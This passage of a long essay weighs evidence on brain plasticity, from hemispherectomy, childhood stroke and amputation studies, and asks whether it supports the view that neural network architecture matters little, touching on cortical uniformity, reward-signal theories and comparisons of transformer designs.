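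Normal networks don't prove normal function either. *Complete hemispherotomy leads to lateralized functional organization and lower level of consciousness* describes two children whose disconnected right hemispheres kept their network organisation despite low blood flow. The scans show that one hemisphere can keep a typical layout, but behavioural tests are needed to show what it can do.

Neuroscience News' *Word and Face Recognition Can Be Adequately Supported With Half a Brain* describes the largest such test, in which Michael Granovetter, Marlene Behrmann and colleagues studied 40 people who had lost a hemisphere in childhood. In most adults, reading words relies more on the left hemisphere and recognising faces more on the right. Participants briefly saw two words that differed by at most one letter, such as "soap" and "soup", or two faces, and said whether they were the same. Their average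 accuracy was above 80%, less than 10% below that of people with two hemispheres, and it didn't depend on which hemisphere they had lost. Behrmann told Pitt Med's *Overheard* that if the hemispheres were preprogrammed, children without a left hemisphere might never learn to read.

In a second experiment, the researchers showed the words and faces on one side of the visual field, so that people with two hemispheres also had to rely mainly on one at first. The patients still did worse. The researchers suggest that words and faces compete for space in the remaining hemisphere, which they call "neural crowding". Alternatively, the second hemisphere may still have helped the healthy participants after the first moments.

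The term *crowding* more often refers to language. According to *Structural White Matter Correlates of the Crowding Effect*, the right hemisphere may preserve language at the expense of nonverbal abilities after damage to the left. Kliemann's six participants showed this pattern in their scores, which averaged 106 for verbal comprehension and 85 for perceptual skills (the population average is 100). All six did better on the verbal part. But four of them had lost the right hemisphere, so their language probably didn't have to move. A simpler explanation for those four is that they lost the hemisphere that normally does more of the perceptual work. Seeing only half the visual field may also have lowered their scores.

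### Age, cause and the state of the brain before surgery

When surgeons disconnect a child's language-dominant hemisphere, the other hemisphere can take over much of language, even several years after the child has learned to speak. Varadkar and Tisdall (2016), in *Language after Hemispherotomy in Rasmussen Syndrome*, describe six children in Paris who had their language-dominant left hemisphere disconnected between the ages of four and eight. Rasmussen syndrome is an inflammatory disease that usually damages only one hemisphere, and four of the children had already lost some language before the operation. Their verbal comprehension returned to the normal range, but this took three to eight years. They remained weak at judging grammar, repeating words and producing sentences.

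An earlier operation doesn't guarantee a better result. Among Kliemann's participants, the one with the highest verbal score, 118, had surgery at 11, a year after Rasmussen syndrome began. The one with the lowest, 91, had surgery at three months for a malformation present from birth. Six people are too few to establish a trend, but these two cases show why the effect of age is hard to separate from that of the cause. A child with Rasmussen syndrome may have had years of normal development first, while a malformation can disturb development from the start. For strokes in childhood, *Structural networking of the developing brain* reports that a younger age at injury was associated with weaker cognitive performance overall, though the relationship was not linear.

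Much of the adjustment may also come before the surgery. *Hemihydranencephaly*, a paper about people born with only one hemisphere, cites a study by Pulsifer and colleagues of 71 children who had a hemispherectomy at an average age of seven. Their cognitive performance changed little after the operation, so the half of the cortex that surgeons removed was probably contributing little by then. A diseased hemisphere can also interfere with the healthy one, so when abilities seem to return quickly after surgery, the healthy hemisphere may have acquired them beforehand.

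### Language after a stroke

A stroke cuts off the blood supply to part of the brain and kills tissue there. In most adults, the main language areas are in the left hemisphere, and damage to them can cause *aphasia*, a loss of the ability to speak or understand language. *The long-term negative impact of childhood stroke on language* reports that about 30% of adults who have a stroke develop aphasia, and that fewer than 24% of them recover fully within 18 months. Recovery relies heavily on surviving tissue near the damage, and the right hemisphere can help only to a limited extent.

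The outcome is very different when a similar stroke happens around birth. *Functional partitioning of sentence processing and emotional prosody* reports on people who had a large left-hemisphere stroke as infants and took language tests many years later. They did well on word structure and on understanding simple and complex sentences. When they listened to sentences in a scanner, the active areas were in the right hemisphere, in positions that mirrored the usual left-hemisphere areas and with a similar arrangement.

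Other accounts of early stroke are much less encouraging. *Against cortical reorganisation* stresses that most patients develop lifelong disabilities, which can affect movement, thinking and other behaviour. *Arterial Presumed Perinatal Ischemic Stroke* describes a five-year-old girl whose language was ten months behind her age and who could not understand complex questions. Children who had a stroke around birth often score below their peers on language tests well into middle childhood, but epilepsy accounts for a large part of the difference. Those without epilepsy often have only subtle language problems, or none. So language can recover well even when other abilities don't, and a child's prospects depend on whether the rest of the brain is healthy.

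### Why language moves to the matching area

After a large early stroke in the left hemisphere, language usually moves to the right hemisphere. If any free cortex could learn language, it might move to the healthy tissue closest to the damage instead. The right hemisphere has areas in the same positions as the left hemisphere's language areas, with similar connections to hearing and to the control of the mouth. It would be much harder for the information needed for language to reach an area at the back of the brain that mainly receives visual signals.

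The right-hemisphere areas also already help process speech. *Right Structural and Functional Reorganization in Four-Year-Old Children* points out that the right hemisphere does more of the processing of speech melody and rhythm, which may help infants learn language. It argues that the pathways on the right probably contribute to language development from early on. If so, language would be expanding into areas that already support it. In most adults these areas have long had a smaller role, which may be why they can't take over to the same extent.

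In the left hemisphere, the dorsal language pathway runs along the upper side of the language areas and helps people repeat what they hear. The ventral pathway runs below it. According to *Structural networking of the developing brain*, the ventral pathway doesn't seem able to compensate for early damage to the dorsal one, even though it is nearby and also involved in language. If language doesn't move to the right hemisphere, a child with this damage may have lasting trouble repeating speech.

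### When one area depends on another

A woman known as EG has lacked most of her left temporal lobe, the part of the brain behind the ear, presumably since birth. She has normal language, and her language areas are in her right hemisphere. *The cerebellum specializes for language* (Wang, Tuckute and colleagues, 2026) notes that the remaining tissue in her left hemisphere doesn't respond to language. This includes the frontal lobe, which has language areas in most people. One explanation is that the frontal areas specialise in language only if they can work with temporal areas on the same side. But this is a single case, and the right hemisphere may instead have taken over all language processing, so that the left frontal areas weren't needed for it.

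The cerebellum, a separate structure at the back of the brain, also has areas that respond to language. Each side mainly exchanges signals with the opposite side of the cortex, so these areas are usually more active on the right. In EG they were more active on the left, and more strongly than in 73 of 74 people with typical brains. Language activity in EG's cerebellum had therefore largely switched sides along with language activity in the cortex.

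But the right side of EG's cerebellum also had a small area that responded to language and not to a difficult memory task. To check whether the remains of her left cortex were responsible, the researchers looked at C1, a 14-year-old girl born without a left hemisphere. The right side of her cerebellum responded to spoken stories in nearly the usual places, with a correlation of 0.72 between her map and the typical one. They conclude that some of the cerebellum's organisation doesn't depend on input from the opposite cortex. The evidence comes from two people, and C1's scans compared stories with silence or rest, so some of her responses may be to sound in general. Still, if the finding holds, a region can be suited to language before it receives any training signals from its usual partner area.

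### The missing hand's place in the cortex

The primary somatosensory cortex is a strip of brain tissue that receives touch signals and contains a map of the body. Each finger has its own patch, and the face's area is next to the hand's. In the 1980s, Michael Merzenich and colleagues amputated monkeys' fingers and found that the missing finger's patch came to respond to the fingers on either side. Other researchers cut off sensation from a monkey's whole arm, and its hand area later responded to touch on the lower face. Scientists described these changes as neighbouring body parts invading the vacant territory, but *Brain (re)organisation following amputation* notes that the face produced a much weaker response in the hand area than in its own, and that much of the change may come from connections that already existed.

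People who have lost an arm often still feel it, as a *phantom limb*. In *Hand-to-Face Remapping But No Differences in Temporal Discrimination*, researchers brushed the faces of amputees with a cotton swab, and 42.1% of those who had lost an arm or hand felt the touch in the missing limb. The researchers took this as evidence that the cortex had changed, but they inferred the change from what people felt.

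Part of the apparent invasion comes from labelling each spot by its strongest input, as in the maps of the kittens' visual cortex. Suppose a spot responds with a strength of 10 to the index finger and 6 to the middle finger. If the index finger is gone, the spot is labelled as belonging to the middle finger, even though the spot's response to that finger is still 6.

Wesselink, Sanders and colleagues (2022), in *Malleability of the cortical hand map following a finger nerve block*, tested this by numbing the right index finger of 15 volunteers. With the finger numb, the volunteers felt the direction of fine grooves correctly 53% of the time, about what guessing would give, down from 98%. The index finger's patch of cortex did not respond more to the neighbouring fingers. Those fingers seemed to take over the patch when the researchers left the index finger out of the analysis, but they seemed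 to do so just as much in scans without the anaesthetic, analysed the same way.

The anaesthetic did make the patches for the other fingers 21.7% less selective. Wesselink and colleagues attribute this to the fingers sharing many of the same brain cells. Their experiment lasted hours, so it can't rule out slower changes in monkeys that had lost a finger for good.

To study slower changes, Schone, Maimon-Mor and colleagues (2025), in *Stable cortical body maps before and after arm amputation*, scanned three adults twice before they had an arm amputated and again three and six months afterward. One returned after a year and a half and another after five years. During each scan, participants moved their fingers or, after the amputation, their phantom fingers. Muscles in the remaining part of the arm contracted when they moved their phantom fingers, which shows that they were not just imagining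 the movement.

For each finger, the pattern of activity six months after the amputation closely matched the pattern before it, with correlations from 0.68 to 0.91. Correlations for 16 people with both arms were in the same range. A program trained on the earlier scans to distinguish the fingers could also identify phantom movements at the last session, with an accuracy of about 90% for two participants and 67% for the third, all well above chance. Activity from lip movements had not shifted into the hand area. It was no greater there in 26 people who had lost an arm or hand an average of 23.5 years earlier, which suggests that it doesn't gradually spread into the hand area later either.

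The study followed only three people, and in two of them the missing hand's fingers had become a little harder to tell apart than those of the other hand. All three were adults, and Schone and colleagues mention that other researchers have observed remapping in children. Since the participants attempted movements, the preserved hand map may depend on signals from the brain's movement areas. Some of the same cells could also respond to touch elsewhere on the body, and some researchers think that preservation and reorganisation can coexist. But the results are hard to reconcile with the idea that a lost hand's area becomes vacant and its neighbours take it over.

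Maps in the adult brain can change when the signals that reach them change. After surgeons repair a cut nerve in the hand, its fibres grow back without guidance, and some reach the wrong finger. *Cutting a nerve of the hand alters the organization of digit maps* (Weber, Marshall and colleagues, 2026) compared 21 people with such repairs and 30 without. In a random pairing of a patient and a control, the patient's map would be the less typical one about 89% of the time. The researchers think the regrown nerves probably account for this, while the cortex's own circuits may have stayed much the same. But the map of the patients' uninjured hand was also less typical than in controls, which doesn't easily fit that explanation. The researchers found no convincing link between altered maps and how well patients could use or feel with the injured hand.

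Even if a neighbouring finger took over the patch completely, that would be little evidence that the tissue is general-purpose. The patch would still process touch, so its input would be new but its computation would not, and Makin and Krakauer's definition of reorganisation requires both to be new.

### Who takes part in these studies

Published recoveries probably look better than the average outcome. Kliemann and colleagues describe their six participants as "high-functioning". The study of crowding included only people who could spend about two hours in a scanner and take tests on two consecutive days, which many patients with severe disabilities could not do. EG and C1 interest researchers partly because their language is normal.

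Surgeons select patients too. They generally reserve hemispherectomy for people who have already lost useful movement in the hand opposite the damaged hemisphere, so these patients lose less function from the surgery than a healthy person would. Language has often developed in the other hemisphere by then.

Schone's study had a similar problem. Only three of 18 possible participants completed it. The reasons for exclusion included severe disability, no control of the hand and surgical complications. All three had vivid phantom fingers that they could move at will, and people without such sensations might have a less stable map.

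How cases are selected matters less for showing that something is possible, since one person with normal language and no left hemisphere is enough to prove that the right hemisphere can support language. Selection matters a great deal for claims about how adaptable brains usually are, which people tend to base on the most remarkable cases.

### Spare tissue or general-purpose tissue

The abilities that return best after the loss of a hemisphere are those that the other hemisphere can already support to some degree. It has areas in the right places for language, reading and faces, and they receive suitable signals. Fine control of the opposite hand doesn't return, and neither does sight in the missing half of the visual field, even though the remaining visual cortex can process images. A likely reason is that the remaining hemisphere has few or no connections to the fingers of that hand or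 to that half of the scene.

The failures are therefore compatible with the cortex having a general learning method, since no method can learn from signals that never arrive. The successes are strong evidence that a young brain has spare matching tissue, but only weak evidence that this tissue is general-purpose, because a spare area with similar connections and perhaps similar built-in tendencies would produce the same result. The best support for flexibility is that either hemisphere alone can learn to handle both words and faces fairly well.

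Early damage to the language areas on both sides would be a better test, because it would leave no matching area for language to move to. If a child with such damage learned to speak normally using an unrelated part of the cortex, a spare matching area could not explain it. Studies of people who lost one hemisphere or had a stroke on one side can't provide this test, because their participants recovered with the help of a largely healthy hemisphere.

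## Does the brain evidence carry over to artificial networks?

The experiments on animals and patients support the first premise of the argument from the brain, that brain tissue can take on new work, but mostly for young brains and for tissue already suited to that work. The argument still requires two inferences, from flexible tissue to one general learning method and from that method to artificial networks.

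### One circuit, repeated

In 1978, Vernon Mountcastle proposed that all parts of the neocortex, the layered sheet that makes up most of the human cortex, work on a common principle. The sheet looks like many copies of one small unit, a column of cells running through its depth. *Three Controversial Hypotheses Concerning Computation in the Primate Cortex* (Dean, Corrado and Shlens, 2012) describes large columns of about 60,000 cells, with roughly a thousand times as many connections, most of them no more than a couple of millimetres long. According to the *cortical uniformity* hypothesis, every column runs the same basic procedure, and the signals an area receives determine whether it handles vision or touch.

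Mountcastle was more careful than many who cite him. In his later review, *The columnar organization of the neocortex* (1997), he wrote that columns are basically similar within one large division of the cortex, but may differ between divisions in their cells, their connections and their "mode of neuronal processing". Elsewhere, he listed as one of the field's central questions whether different areas perform different operations. AI researchers mostly encountered a bolder version of his idea. According to Cannell's *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine*, Jeff Hawkins's 2004 book *On Intelligence* popularised the ferret experiments as evidence for a single cortical learning algorithm.

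Cannell also argues from the size of the genome. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, or 6 billion bits, and he puts the number of connections in the brain at about 100 trillion. Even if the entire genome were used to describe connections, it would have only one bit for every 17,000 of them, so genes can't list the connections individually. They can specify a pattern that growth repeats across an area, such as the primary visual cortex with its 200 million neurons.

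This shows that most of the detail in the brain's wiring must come from repetition, chance or learning, but the inherited part could still matter a lot. A programmer can describe an LSTM or a transformer in a page or two of code, yet the choice between them made a large difference to what the networks could learn from a given amount of compute.

### How uniform the tissue is

Early cell counts seemed to support the hypothesis. *The large numbers of minicolumns in the primary visual cortex* reports that these counts gave 80 to 120 neurons in any cylinder of cortex 30 micrometres wide, across several areas and species. The main exception was the primary visual cortex of primates, with about 270. Later work has not confirmed this uniformity. In monkeys, for example, one common type of neuron has simpler branches in the primary visual cortex than in visual areas further forward.

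The cells themselves also differ between cortical areas. Jorstad, Close and colleagues (2023), in *Transcriptomic cytoarchitecture reveals principles of human neocortex organization*, classified cells from eight areas of the human cortex by which genes were active in each. The study's preprint reports that all eight areas had a very similar make-up across 24 broad classes of cell, but that the proportions of excitatory neurons, which stimulate other cells, varied strikingly. Some types of excitatory neuron occurred only in the primary visual cortex, in the layer where visual signals arrive.

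That area also supplied most of what researchers know about the "canonical microcircuit", a standard wiring diagram for the cortex. The diagram in *Developing Concepts for Neuroscience* (2026) comes from recordings in the visual cortex of cats, and its users assume that the same wiring recurs across areas and species. Beul and Hilgetag (2015), in *Towards a “canonical” agranular cortical microcircuit*, object that the primary visual cortex is perhaps the most extreme part of the cortex, with unusually dense and distinct layers. Other areas have fewer cells and less distinct layers, and they think it unlikely that the connections stay the same when the layers differ so much.

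There is evidence on the other side too. *Prediction of future input explains lateral connectivity in primary visual cortex* cites connection patterns that recur across many areas. It also describes an artificial network that learned to predict its upcoming input and developed connections much like those in the visual cortex of mice. This shows how one simple principle could produce one area's wiring, but not that other areas follow it. *An Attempt at a Unified Theory of the Neocortical Microcircuit*, which is sympathetic to uniformity, covers only sensory cortex because there is meaningful evidence that frontal cortex computes differently. It suggests that a layer may be thicker where it has more work to do, but acknowledges that other differences between sensory areas are harder to explain.

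Anatomy alone can't show whether the cortex has one learning method. Transformers that differ in width and depth still learn in the same way, and networks with identical structures can learn very different things if they train on different objectives.

### Why the areas are always in the same places

Neuroscientists find the same areas doing the same jobs in nearly the same places in every human brain, which Cannell acknowledges "seems to strongly favor" the rival theory of inborn modules. When an artificial network is trained twice from different random weights, a unit that detects edges in the first run may do something else in the second. One might expect a general-purpose cortex to vary in the same way.

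The usual reply is that the inputs arrive in fixed places. The visual cortex is at the back of the head because the thalamus sends signals from the eyes there, and areas that build on its results develop nearby. This explains the sensory areas well, and the connections that Tian's team found in newborns suggest that it could extend to some higher ones. But the explanation relies on an inherited plan of which parts connect to which, and such a plan is an architecture. The more of the brain's development this plan explains, the less the brain supports the view that architecture is unimportant.

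Brain tissue may also have several built-in programs, with the input selecting one. A stem cell, for example, can become a liver cell or many other kinds of cell without learning. Visual signals might trigger an inherited program for building visual maps wherever they arrive, including in a ferret's auditory cortex. Reading and playing Go are better evidence for general learning than the ferret results, because evolution can't have prepared a program for either skill, although people may learn them by combining older abilities.

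Most of the experiments also rerouted signals between areas with similar functions. Besides the ferret studies, Dean and colleagues cite Métin and Frost (1989), who routed visual signals to the touch cortex of hamsters and found cells there that responded to angle and direction of movement. Nobody has shown that motor or prefrontal cortex would respond this way. The strongest evidence that an area can take on a very different function comes from people born blind, whose visual cortex is active during language and arithmetic, but researchers still dispute what that activity means.

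The finding that many learning algorithms reproduce the cortex's features is also restricted to the primary sensory cortices. Saxe and colleagues (2011) compared several algorithms, found none clearly better than the rest, and proposed that a similar learning algorithm operates throughout these areas. Dean and colleagues describe this narrower claim as a possibly necessary weakening of the original hypothesis. The narrower claim leaves out most of language, planning and abstract thought.

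The experiment suggests that the data largely determine these early features. This gives some support to the architecture claim without relying on a premise about the brain, because the evidence comes from software. It doesn't prove the one-algorithm hypothesis, though Cannell calls evidence of this kind a "computational proof" of it. If several algorithms produce the same features, we can't tell from the features which algorithm the cortex uses, or whether the areas for touch and vision use the same one.

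A modest version of the second step is therefore plausible. Areas of sensory cortex probably learn in similar ways, within an inherited layout, but the evidence doesn't show that this is true of the whole cortex.

### One flexible design is not every design

The last step, from the cortex to artificial networks, is the weakest. Suppose someone trains the three-letter network on English, then trains fresh copies on Italian, on melodies written as letters and on DNA sequences. Each network, with the same 100 middle units, would learn some of the regularities in its data. The learning method is therefore general, but none of the networks could use a letter that appeared forty letters back.

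Experiments on flexible cortex change its input but not its architecture, so they can't show whether a different architecture would learn as much from the same input. Testing that would require ferrets with a different kind of cortex, which researchers can't produce. The brain evidence shows at most that one architecture can learn many things. That architecture is the product of hundreds of millions of years of selection, so it may be unusually good.

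Cannell tries to connect the brain to artificial networks by listing resemblances, such as local connections and features that develop from data. But the cortex has many loops that feed signals back, whereas a transformer processes each token in a single pass from the first layer to the last. Patches of cortex also can't share weights the way detectors in a convolutional network do. Standard training works out exactly how each weight contributed to the error, and neuroscientists don't agree on whether the brain does anything similar.

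Some of these differences matter, since loops let a single layer follow a long series of swaps. A supporter who dismissed the differences as unimportant would be assuming the conclusion, because the architecture claim is that differences in design don't affect what a system can learn.

The argument can become circular in a second way. Cannell counts deep learning's success as indirect support for his theory of the brain, and *A Decade Later* (2025), a post by the company he now heads, likewise treats ten years of AI progress as validation. The inference is reasonable, because a simple method that can learn vision, speech and Go makes it more believable that the brain uses one. But anyone who has become more confident in a uniform cortex because deep learning works can't then cite the uniform cortex as independent evidence that deep learning will keep working.

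### Bigger brains and bird brains

Comparisons between species are more relevant to the argument, because brains differ in size and design. Dean and colleagues argue, with qualifications, that scaling up the cortex of other primates could account for much of what distinguishes human thought. They cite the biologist Robert Sapolsky, who says the biggest difference between the brains of chimpanzees and humans is that humans have "three times as many neurons", because cells divide for more rounds before birth. If each round doubled the number of cells, two extra rounds would be more than enough to produce this difference. They also cite evidence that humans needed no new cortical areas.

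Comparing humans with chimpanzees is a weaker test of the scale claim than comparing GPT-2 with GPT-3, because the two species differ in more than brain size. Dean and colleagues mention more than 100 genes that are more active in the human cortex than in the chimpanzee's, and a class of large spindle-shaped neurons that are bigger and more numerous in humans. People also learn from a culture that has accumulated knowledge for thousands of years, so the difference in ability isn't all due to the brain.

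Growth may also have depended on an earlier change in the brain's design. Patel has cited work by the neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel, which found that as brains get heavier, the number of neurons rises faster in primates than in rodents. If so, primates gained more from a larger brain than rodents would have, much as a transformer gains more from extra compute than an LSTM does.

Birds are a better test of the architecture claim. Their brains lack the six-layered sheet that mammals have, yet crows and parrots solve problems that many mammals can't. This suggests intelligence doesn't require one particular arrangement of cells. But architecture also includes how cells connect, and some neuroscientists think the corresponding cells in birds and mammals connect in similar patterns. If so, birds would be further evidence that intelligence relies on one good circuit.

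### Marblestone: rewards instead of architecture

Adam Marblestone used to work on neuroscience at Google DeepMind and now heads the non-profit Convergent Research. In December 2025, he told Patel, in *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain*, that AI researchers looking for the source of the brain's advantage have neglected what a system is trained to achieve. A language model mostly has one simple objective, but his "personal hunch" is that evolution gave the brain many, for different areas and stages of development.

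He relies on a theory by Steve Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety. Byrnes divides the brain into a *learning subsystem* and a *steering subsystem*. The learning subsystem includes the neocortex and starts out with little useful knowledge. The steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is largely fixed at birth and supplies reflexes, rewards and other signals that train the learning subsystem.

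The difficulty for such a theory is that evolution can't have produced rules about things a person learns to recognise only later. Marblestone uses the fear of spiders to explain Byrnes's solution. An inborn circuit makes a person flinch when something small and dark moves quickly towards them. Another circuit receives signals from the cortex and learns to predict the flinch. Once the cortex has a concept of spiders, that concept helps with the prediction, so the second circuit comes to respond to it. The person then shudders when told there is a spider on their back, even though no inborn rule covers words.

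Marblestone's Asterisk essay *the sweet lesson of neuroscience* describes how such signals could build on one another. In a model that Ullman, Harari and Dorfman published in 2012, an infant starts with a detector for events in which one object makes another move. The detector picks out hands, since they cause much of the movement an infant sees. Because people tend to look at what their hands are doing, an infant who can find hands and faces can learn to tell where someone is looking. This helps the infant attend to the same things as an adult.

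Some biological evidence fits the theory. A 2023 study found a disproportionate number of the mouse brain's cell types in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. Marblestone would expect this, because a learning area can repeat one pattern, while each inborn reaction needs its own wiring and probably its own kinds of cell. Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of neuron that release dopamine, a chemical involved in learning from reward, and these train different parts of the fly's memory centre. In young songbirds, dopamine neurons respond to how closely a note matches an older bird's song, but these error signals fade when the singer is performing to a mate.

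These findings make it likely that animals learn from many specialised signals. They don't show that these signals are why people can learn from so little data. Marblestone also concedes that Byrnes's theory is "far from validated in its details".

If Marblestone is right, the architecture claim gains support and the scale claim is weakened. He writes that modern AI has "substantially mastered" architectures and learning rules, which would mean that a fairly ordinary network could learn much more efficiently with better training signals. He doesn't dispute that growth produced most past gains, but on his view more parameters, tokens and compute are partly an inefficient substitute for signals that nobody has tried. Past growth would then be a poor guide to where the next gains will come from.

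Amodei's list of seven factors also includes the objective, but his main requirement is that it can keep scaling. Marblestone wants a large set of specific objectives, perhaps a thousand lines of code about faces, friends and spiders. This is close to the built-in knowledge that Sutton warns against. If researchers wrote such code by hand, general methods that use more computation might overtake it, as happened in chess and speech recognition. Marblestone could answer that Sutton's examples concern knowledge of how to solve a problem, whereas his own objectives only direct a learner's attention.

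He also gives architecture a larger role than the interview's summary does, which says the brain's "secret sauce is its reward functions, not its architecture". He told Patel that evolution may have changed the architecture too. He mentioned a project, based on the work of the neuroscientist Doris Tsao, to design vision systems around the assumption that objects have surfaces and can hide one another, which might reduce the training the systems need. The steering subsystem itself consists of a large amount of inherited wiring, which could be called a reward function or part of the architecture, depending on where one draws the boundary of the network.

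Marblestone suggests that any area of cortex may be able to predict any part of its input from any other part, while a language model predicts only what comes next. Diffusion language models are a step toward this kind of prediction, so they provide a rough test of the idea. Xu and colleagues found that their advantage over standard models on limited text disappeared once the standard models were trained with strong weight decay. Nobody has run a comparable test of the inborn rewards, which are the more important part of his argument.

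### Experiments on the networks themselves

Researchers can now test directly whether one artificial architecture suits many kinds of data. A transformer needs only a sequence of pieces, each represented as a list of numbers with a label for its position. The pieces can be tokens in text, short slices of a sound recording, or amino acids in a protein. For images, they can be small squares, so a picture of 224 by 224 pixels divided into squares of 16 by 16 gives 196 pieces. The attention layers are much the same in every case.

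Training one network design on different kinds of data is like the ferret experiments but with better controls, since researchers know exactly what the network contained before training and can repeat the experiment as often as they like. But like the ferret experiments, it shows only that one design is versatile. Comparisons of different designs on the same data bear on the architecture claim, and their results are mixed. Convolutional networks kept up with transformers on photographs, but ordinary networks fell behind equivariant ones at predicting the forces between atoms.

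*Pretrained Transformers as Universal Computation Engines* (2021) went further and reused a network's learned weights on new kinds of data. The researchers froze the attention layers and most of the other weights in GPT-2, which had already been trained on text, and trained only the first and last layers, the position labels and the settings that normalise the numbers inside the network. The resulting network did about as well as transformers or LSTMs trained from scratch on numerical calculation, image classification and predicting how proteins fold. The researchers suggested that the attention layers had learned something close to general-purpose computation.

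The setup resembles sensory substitution in an adult, where a trained system receives a new kind of signal through a new input. As in some of the brain studies, the result depended on details of the method. Later in 2021, Rothermel, Li and colleagues repeated the comparison in *Don't Sweep your Learning Rate under the Rug*, tuning the learning rate separately for each version. Training on text still helped with other kinds of data, but only when all the weights could change. They concluded that the frozen network's success was an artefact of poor tuning.

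Evidence that different designs come to represent the world in the same way would be more relevant to the architecture claim. In their 2024 paper on the Platonic representation hypothesis, Huh, Cheung and colleagues checked whether language models and vision models agree on which items are most alike. Better language models agreed more closely with a vision model, but the highest score was about 0.16 out of a possible 1, and the researchers left open whether this is a strong match. Some other measures of similarity can rise just because the networks are wider. The trend is interesting, but the measured agreement is far from showing that design has stopped mattering.

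Protein folding is the most instructive comparison because a specialised design succeeded there first. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 has components that track pairs of amino acids and make the distances among any three of them fit together as the sides of a triangle. In 2025, Apple researchers released SimpleFold, which replaces these components with ordinary transformer blocks. With 3 billion parameters, it is competitive with leading specialised systems on standard tests.

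SimpleFold shows that the special components aren't necessary for good predictions. But it learned from about 9 million structures, nearly all of them predicted by earlier models rather than measured in a laboratory. Specialised designs, including one with built-in geometry, had learned a great deal from far fewer measured structures, and the general design could then learn from their output. This fits the middle reading, that a general architecture can reach a similar result but may need far more data.

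### What the brain can still contribute

These experiments make the analogy with the brain largely unnecessary for the architecture claim. When Dean and colleagues wrote in 2012, and even when Cannell published his essay in 2015, artificial networks had mastered few tasks, and the brain was one of the main reasons to think that a general learning method could work at all. Researchers can now train these networks on almost any data and compare them with other designs. Evidence from ferrets can't remove the limits those comparisons find, such as the LSTM's trouble with copying.

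The brain remains useful as evidence that a physical system can learn a language without trillions of words, since children do it. This doesn't show whether children need fewer words because of inherited connections, better objectives, a better learning rule or information from the other senses, and Marblestone doesn't claim to know. He wants neuroscientists to map the whole mouse brain so that they can examine its architecture, learning rules and training signals separately.
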